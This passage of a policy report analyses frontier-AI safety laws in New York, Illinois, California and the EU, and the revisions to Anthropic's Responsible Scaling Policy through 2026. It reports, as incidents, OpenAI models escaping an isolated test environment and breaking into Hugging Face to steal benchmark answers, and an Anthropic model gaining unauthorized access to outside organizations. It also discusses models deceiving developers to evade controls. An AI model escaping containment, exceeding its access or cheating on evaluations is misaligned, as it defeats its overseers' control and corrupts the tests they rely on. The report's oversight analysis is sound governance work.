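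The amendment also brought the penalties close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Illinois deals most directly with the problem of proof. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable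 requirement.

The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with its legal duties, which include following its own framework, and describes any material deviations. The report must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

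With this access, an auditor could check things that outsiders have not been able to, such as whether a company ran its tests on time or met its own security standard. The audit would be much less useful for decision rights, because vague wording would limit an audit in the same way that it limits a prosecution. An auditor could find that the right official had signed a form declaring the safeguards sufficient, but would have no written standard for judging that decision.

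EU law depends less on the wording of each company's framework. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, so a company cannot avoid the duty by promising little. The code of practice explains how to comply, partly through a safety framework. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must demonstrate compliance in another way. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models than any of the state laws and more kinds of harm, including violations of rights and damage to the environment.

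European regulators may also see more than the public does. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as only a public summary of the framework it maintains under the code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies. The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in yearly sales would be €300 million.

Courts or Congress could still override the state laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to replace them with a lighter national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both the New York and California laws could conflict with this policy. California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply where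 federal law preempts it.

### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that the models had worked independently for days. Johnston pointed out that OpenAI had excused itself in February by arguing that its model lacked long-range autonomy, and asked "where are the safeguards now". By July, however, the clause he relied on was only in the voluntary framework.

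The breach may not have been a reportable incident under SB 53. An incident generally has to involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. Otherwise, it counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. There is an exception for tests designed to elicit such behavior. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, apparently not to see whether the models would escape, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exception applies.

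Other states responded outside the frontier AI laws. In an August 4 letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and several counterparts wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was secure. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that the officials, all Republicans, also accused the company of running the test without its normal safeguards against dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI promised them a technical report after it completed its review.

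Consumer protection law is another possible route. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, before the breach, under its law against deceptive trade practices and for fraudulent misrepresentation. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case concerns the safety of ChatGPT and does not appear to be based on a safety framework. A state could try the same theory against a company that made a false claim about its framework, but it might struggle to show that the claim misled consumers, since few of them read these documents.

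The European inquiry has gone further. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. They cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use, which companies' frameworks also address.

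It is unclear whether the AI Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about its reach, with some arguing that its research exemption covers tests like these. That exemption seems to fit OpenAI's unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had recently gone on the market. California's SB 53 has no such gap, because it requires frameworks to address risks from internal use as well.

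Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could begin that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

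## February to July 2026: Anthropic replaces its pause rule

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. It dropped the earlier rule that the company had to stop training or hold back a model if the required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, and both depend on what its competitors are doing.

### When Anthropic would now delay

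Under version 2.2, the pause depended on Anthropic's own models and their security. Anthropic could resume training once it met the ASL-3 security standard, even if its safeguards against misuse were unfinished. It also had to write procedures for such a pause and run exercises.

In version 3.0, Anthropic deals with delays in an appendix on competitors, which covers three scenarios:

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* It has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get there. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
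- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's safeguard is significantly better than its own and that it could match it at similar or lower cost. It will make "a significant effort" to do so but will not necessarily delay anything.

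A highly capable model is, roughly, one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic has no stated duty to delay a model below that level, even one that could help people make biological weapons.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build a highly capable model, and one rival has convincing safeguards while the other has almost none. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not alone in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures. This may be the most likely situation, since one careless competitor is enough to create it.

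The appendix doesn't specify who decides whether a scenario applies. Anthropic writes only that it will often lack information and will have to use its "best judgment". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on plans that follow from a Risk Report, so presumably they would judge how far ahead Anthropic is, how good its rivals' safeguards are and whether its own argument is strong. Both promises to delay are therefore decision rights. A reader with the company's records could find a breach only if those two had concluded that a scenario applied and then ignored that conclusion.

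The new policy also treats uncertainty differently. Under version 2.2, doubt about a model led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic now has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it may go ahead when it is unsure about them.

### What became of the old rules

| Rule in version 2.2 | What version 3.0 has instead |
|---|---|
| Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
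| Security against theft by states once AI dramatically accelerates scaling | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A written case that misalignment risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation to the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches it | No equivalent |
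| Full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Tell the board and the trust before going ahead with a model that needs ASL-3 | Tell them promptly after approving a Risk Report |
| Notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | No equivalent |
| Procedures and exercises for a pause | No equivalent |

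Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds, along with cyberattacks, which it had only kept under assessment. GovAI notes that Anthropic does not explain why in the new policy.

The board and the trust used to learn of the decision before Anthropic went ahead. Risk Reports are not tied to releases, so Anthropic can now release a new model between reports, and no clause requires it to tell either body first.

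Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had. For models able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, it promises in its table of thresholds that "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". Someone with access could test this by running the same attacks on the old and new classifiers, so the promise counts as a binding rule. That classification is open to some doubt because a footnote describes that column of the table as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, and the matching passage in the Frontier Safety Roadmap begins with "We plan to".

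### Version 3.0, part by part

| Part | Clause | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Industry recommendations | A developer "should make a strong argument" that its models are safe | Aspiration |
| Existing protections | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Binding rule, with some doubt |
| Roadmap | Publish it and report whether goals are met | Binding rule |
| Roadmap | The dated goals themselves | Aspiration |
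| Risk Reports | Publish one every three to six months | Binding rule |
| Risk Reports | Chief executive and officer decide whether the assessment is adequate | Decision right |
| Risk Reports | Board and trust approve a report that leans heavily on comparison with competitors | Decision right |
| External review | Required for highly capable models if redactions are significant | Decision right |
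| External review | Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic | Binding rule |
| Governance | Give staff more than one person to whom they can report violations | Binding rule |
| Competitors | Delay in two scenarios | Decision right |
| Competitors | Make an effort to match a better safeguard | Aspiration |

All the clear binding rules concern procedure. They govern what Anthropic publishes, who may review it and how staff can complain. None of them requires Anthropic to stop developing or deploying a model.

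Most of the old policy's substance is now in the industry recommendations. For each of four thresholds, Anthropic describes the argument that a developer should be able to make. At the highest, for example, a developer should show that even its most privileged insiders, including its chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but cannot commit to following them on its own. Ideally, it writes, third parties would decide which developers have to make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

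The Risk Reports are a considerable addition. In them, Anthropic must describe the danger that remains after its safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and review decisions it made between reports. The reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic published the first report, of more than 100 pages, alongside version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August, about six months later, so the company appears to have met the deadline.

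Some duties in the reports are weaker than they look. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what it has described, "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It could therefore drop a safeguard and still comply by saying so in the next report, although it adds that it should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

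The rules on reviewers are much stricter. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be related to, dating or living with anyone who works there. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with redactions only for legal reasons, and may publish their criticisms. In February, however, Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review and that it was running pilots.

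The most important new decision right covers reports that depend heavily on comparison with competitors. In the example of the two rivals, Anthropic would probably defend going ahead by arguing that the careless rival posed much of the danger anyway. If that argument played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the report, which gives the trust its first veto under the policy. So in the hardest case, Anthropic has replaced a rule with a vote. But it doesn't specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role". If the chief executive and the officer do, they could avoid the vote by giving other reasons.

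### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in just over four months. Version 3.1, dated April 2, states that the appendix does not prevent the company from pausing in other circumstances. Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix does not require it. According to Anthropic, this was also true of version 3.0. The statement is an aspiration, since Anthropic could pause without it. It became relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

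The same update loosened the internal check on Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticize each draft. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has only had to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from people who worked on the report.

Version 3.2, dated April 29, made the largest change to decision rights. Until then, Anthropic chose its outside reviewers "in consultation with" the board and the trust. Now it consults the board but needs the trust's approval, which gives the trust more power than the directors over this choice. The trust can also request an outside review of any Risk Report, whether or not the models are highly capable, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These changes make outside review much less dependent on management. But the review may be "public or private", and the trust cannot use it to block a release.

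In version 3.3, from May 26, Anthropic redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model reached it if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace, in everything from designing the agent to spreading it, a leading specialist whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred or so. This requires greater ability, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, so it is hard to tell whether more or fewer models would qualify.

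Version 3.4, from July 8, now requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it lets a report leave out models deployed in the 30 days before publication. It also lets different outside reviewers read different sections, so perhaps none of them would see the full argument. Version 3.4 still appears to be the latest version in early December 2026.

### Anthropic's case for the change

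Anthropic's main argument is that its rivals would not pause with it, and that if it paused alone it would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic also cited what it had learned from running the policy for two and a half years.

One lesson Anthropic drew was that thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models now passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking competitors or governments to do the same. It also found the US government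 more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the later safeguards. It cited RAND's fifth and highest security level, which is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable attackers and which RAND calls "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

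These arguments are not equally good. The ambiguity of thresholds explains why the policy did little to persuade others, but version 2.2 already dealt with it sensibly by assuming the worst, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The RAND example is less relevant than it seems. Anthropic now recommends security roughly at RAND's *fourth* level for its highest threshold, although under the old policy it had expected that it might need something stronger than ASL-4. If nobody can build the necessary safeguards, a pause rule would lead to a long pause, as its supporters intended. That is a bad result only if other companies carry on. The case for replacing the rule therefore depends mostly on Anthropic's prediction about its rivals, which may well be correct but had not yet come true.

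GovAI reports another justification, which is stronger than the argument from ambiguity. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold, while conceding that this took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The new policy reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable, and deciding that it is could still lead to a delay.

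### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics complain that Anthropic won trust by promising to stop, then withdrew the promise when stopping became a real possibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that "almost no meaningful commitments" remained on decisions about releasing models. He observed that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He is right about releases, though he gives the procedural rules little credit.

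Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he gave his own views rather than the company's, he accepted that it had been easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". But he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and wrote that the text had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

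The earlier versions support the first of these claims, since the board could amend the policy from the beginning and Anthropic said so. The second is accurate only from October 2024. The 2023 text made an exception only for an extreme emergency, which did not cover ordinary commercial competition, so for the first thirteen months readers were right to think that the pause did not depend on commercial rivals.

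Version 2.2 still contained the broader exception of October 2024, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful rival posed a serious risk. It was in footnote 17, attached to the clause on amendments. The executive summary included Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but not the exception.

Anthropic did not claim to be using this exception in February 2026. By its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The footnote therefore shows only that the promise was conditional. Anthropic instead used its power to amend the rule, before it needed grounds to depart from it.

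People also disagree about how explicit the promise was. Karnofsky described the biggest change as a move away from "implied" commitments to pause, but according to GovAI, others think the word "implied" understates those commitments. The policy's earlier versions partly support both views. The 2023 policy explicitly required a pause at each new level. Version 2.2 explicitly required one only for ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had put in place by 2026. For later levels, readers had to infer the pause from the general commitment and the rule that Anthropic could deploy or store a model only with the right safeguards.

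Anthropic does not seem to have breached its policy. Nothing public shows that a pause was due before February 24, so "rewritten before it applied" fits best. The charge of a broken promise is fairer as a complaint about how the company presented the policy. For more than two years, it let people believe that the rule was harder to change than it was, and those who relied on that belief have reason to trust its next promise less.

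### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, reacted negatively to the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn intense scrutiny and an actual pause would have credibly warned the world. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and defends going ahead would have much less effect. They also fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open.

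In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the rule and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the rule and use its exception, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the rule, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company will not follow.

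This is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, as they already suspected. But their objection to the second option also applies to the third. Anthropic can still defend a release by arguing that the release adds little to the risk from rivals, so it still has a reason to exaggerate. The main improvement is that the board and the trust may now have to approve the argument. If Anthropic had kept the rule until a rival's conduct forced a decision, it would also have been under more pressure to build the safeguards in the meantime.

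Williams and Freund suggest some easy additions, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals and board approval for models above a certain capability. Anthropic has adopted neither of these in its policy. Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Six weeks after they last updated their article, the trust gained a new power over reviewers. This partly addresses their objection for Risk Reports, but not for the roadmap.

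### How the roadmap goals have fared

Anthropic records changes to its goals on the roadmap page and archives the old wording in *Previous goals*. This makes the roadmap unusually easy to track for a set of aspirations, although the company judges its own results.

| Goal | First target date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how keeping more customer data could improve safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29 |
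| Start one to three unconventional security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two under way by April 2 |
| List the components and costs of an extremely secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Postponed to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | July 1, 2026 | Met by July 8 |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
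| Check Claude's training and behavior against its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty's participants | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Pending |
| Keep central records of AI development and have AI analyze them | January 1, 2027 | Pending |
| Make a broad set of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Pending, with two areas added |

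The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. In February, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet this goal, because doing so was a research problem. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons (eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers) and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

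The result is impressive but does not quite match the original goal. Anthropic had said the work would focus on both chemical and biological weapons, but it reports results only for biological ones. It had also promised to match the *collective* abilities of all participants, but the published figures compare the system with the best single submission each time. Anthropic judges that the system's findings are also more substantial taken together, but it has not yet published the detailed account it promised.

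Anthropic did less well on its goal for Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and principles it wants the model to have. It kept the public version up to date and tested its models against it, but admits that it did not challenge its own arguments about the models' alignment as extensively as it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. This may be a good reason to stop, but the checks were part of the goal. Anthropic retired the goal on October 19, eighteen days after it was due, while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective.

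Anthropic had also loosened part of this goal in July. It had originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. After the July revision, which it called a clarification, the 90 days began only when it deployed a model trained on the new text, so the public version could be out of date for longer.

Ten days before the security study was due, Anthropic announced that it was postponing it. It wanted to use the staff and money for its broader security improvements, and it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had not focused on the physical security planned for the full project.

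Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it cannot meet it. The policy does not require the board or the trust to approve changes to the roadmap, so management can move a date or retire a goal on its own. So far, management appears to have used this power openly and fairly sparingly. But several of the goals Anthropic met on time were modest, such as writing a report or starting a project, and most of the harder ones are not yet due.

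In October, Anthropic added two policy goals. The first is to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies. The second is to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a proposal on ways for governments to control the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against making one.

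## August to December 2026: thresholds, pledges and voluntary delays

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the highest threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the one for AI-accelerated research. Later that month, it said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The policy does not seem to have required the delay, because Anthropic had dropped its pause rule in February.

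### Three wordings of one threshold

Anthropic wants this threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI models do so much of the work of building better models that progress keeps speeding up. New dangers could then appear faster than anyone could build safeguards. The threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

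| Version | When Anthropic meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 24 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, *or* progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 8 | The same, except that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly |

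The change log lists no change to this threshold in versions 3.2 or 3.3. Since April, the second route has also required that automation plausibly explain much of the doubling.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate. Anthropic clarified this in April because readers could have taken version 3.0 to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. That would be easier to reach, since doubling research work does not necessarily double progress.

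The April revision also changed the baseline. Version 3.0 used a fixed historical period, which outsiders could at least try to measure. Version 3.1 used the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and that estimate depends heavily on the company's private data.

The July revision made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools but stays constant with them. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, which could have met the threshold in version 3.1. It does not meet the one in version 3.4, because Anthropic argues that a constant trend is no reason to expect acceleration. This is sensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress.

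In every version, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so the clause is a decision right. Since April, Anthropic has had to count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, which makes the clause stricter.

### The August Risk Report

The July revision took effect a week before the cutoff date for Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic wrote in the report's public version that AI tools had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

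*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was consistent with the estimate but didn't disclose how close it was to the threshold.

Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers seemed further off. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's strongest internal model scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for its researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to use the stronger model only internally.

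Anthropic raised the threshold at about the time its estimate approached the old one. It published its reasons, and there is no evidence that the estimate prompted the change, but the timing resembles that of the insider amendment in May 2025. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects Anthropic to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold.

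### METR's reviews

Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that the company did not adequately support this claim.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

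Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR unusually good access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. In a second document published the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them.

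METR also judged that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October, according to Brinsa. On a simple calculation, these central figures fall short of the threshold. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The baseline is another problem, because Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, while version 3.4 uses the company's fastest sustained rate.

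However, the uncertainty is wide enough that Anthropic could have been on either side of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as basing this on METR's findings and the text of the policy.

Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

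### The determination of November 10

Five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on its current models.

The policy did not require an announcement that week. Each Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed its thresholds, but the next report is not due until about mid-February 2027. The share sale may have hastened the announcement, since a company can be liable for leaving important facts out of its filing for a sale, and METR had just cast doubt on the August report. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

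### What the policy requires at the threshold

Under version 3.4, two of Anthropic's duties depend on this threshold. Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. It must also delay development and deployment as needed if it is clearly in the lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. The policy's company plans and industry recommendations for this threshold are aspirations.

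The duties on review and delay apply to highly capable *models*, but Anthropic can now meet the threshold through its overall pace of progress. If it expects to cross that threshold with future models, it may not have a highly capable model yet. The duty to delay when in the lead also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply before the duty on review.

Anthropic does not appear to have invoked either scenario that requires a delay. One applies when the company is clearly in the lead, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes such evidence unlikely.

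The same finding would probably have had greater consequences under version 2.2. That policy called for security against theft by states once AI dramatically accelerated scaling, and Anthropic had to assume that a model had reached this threshold unless it could show otherwise. Readers could reasonably infer that training or deployment would have to wait for that security. Anthropic replaced this requirement less than nine months before announcing that it had met the new threshold. The old threshold used a different baseline, so it is uncertain whether the old policy would have required a pause in November.

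### Embedded evaluators

In a September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would get such access. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

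This is considerably better than the terms of an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, reviewers who need a company's permission to publish may hesitate to criticize it.

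The Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of some Risk Reports but does not require embedded evaluators. Anthropic could therefore stop embedding them without amending the policy, although the evaluators would notice and could presumably tell the public.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, contains four undertakings that are only "morally binding". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the accord "advocated" steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

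A pledge without legal force can still be a binding rule in this report's sense. A promise to admit evaluators by a certain date would be one, because anyone with the company's records could check whether it had done so. A pledge to advocate admitting evaluators is an aspiration, because a signatory could do that indefinitely without admitting any. If Amodei's description is accurate, the pledge on evaluators is probably an aspiration, though that label is doubtful without an exact statement of the duty.

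The phrase "morally binding" also doesn't specify who decides whether a signatory has broken its commitment or what happens if it has. A moral commitment might still influence a company that depends on its reputation with employees and customers. But it gives governments no power to penalize a signatory that breaks it, and a signatory can withdraw without anyone's consent unless the text requires it.

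In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, had asked even less of the companies themselves. They called on the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. This is a fair criticism of the executives who signed, but most employees cannot stop their company's work, and the statement was about coordination that no single company could provide.

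### The delays announced in November

Amodei published the second essay on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It had therefore delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

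Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei presented this wait as an experiment.

| Step | Clause that required it | What would show that Anthropic had stopped |
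|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | None apparent | Training records, which only insiders and evaluators might see |
| Pause general release of new advanced models | None apparent | A public launch |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | None | Internal usage records |
| Give embedded evaluators employee-like access | None | The evaluators losing their access |

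The closest thing to a basis for the first two steps is Anthropic's aspiration, added in April, to "strongly consider pausing" even when its policy did not require a pause.

If Anthropic added the 14-day wait to its policy, the clause's classification would depend on its wording. The length of the wait is exact, but the wait applies only if a model advances the frontier. Unless the policy defined "advances the frontier", Anthropic would decide which models qualify, which would make the clause a decision right.

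It is less clear who made these decisions. In his account of the training delay, Amodei attributes the decision only to "we". The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant decisions on development and deployment, so McCandlish was presumably involved. The policy did not require a vote by the board or the trust.

Amodei called the steps a start toward voluntarily following the legislation he proposes. Formalizing them is an aspiration, since he described them as "steps which we hope to formalize over time". His proposed law would set a much longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. The government could also block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk.

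### How much time the steps buy

A six-week delay in pretraining sets AI progress back by less than six weeks, because staff can keep improving existing models, designing experiments and preparing the next run. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting organization, thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

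The waiting period could matter more because it would apply to one model after another. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a speculative model, but they suggest that a repeated short wait can delay automation more than a longer one-time delay.

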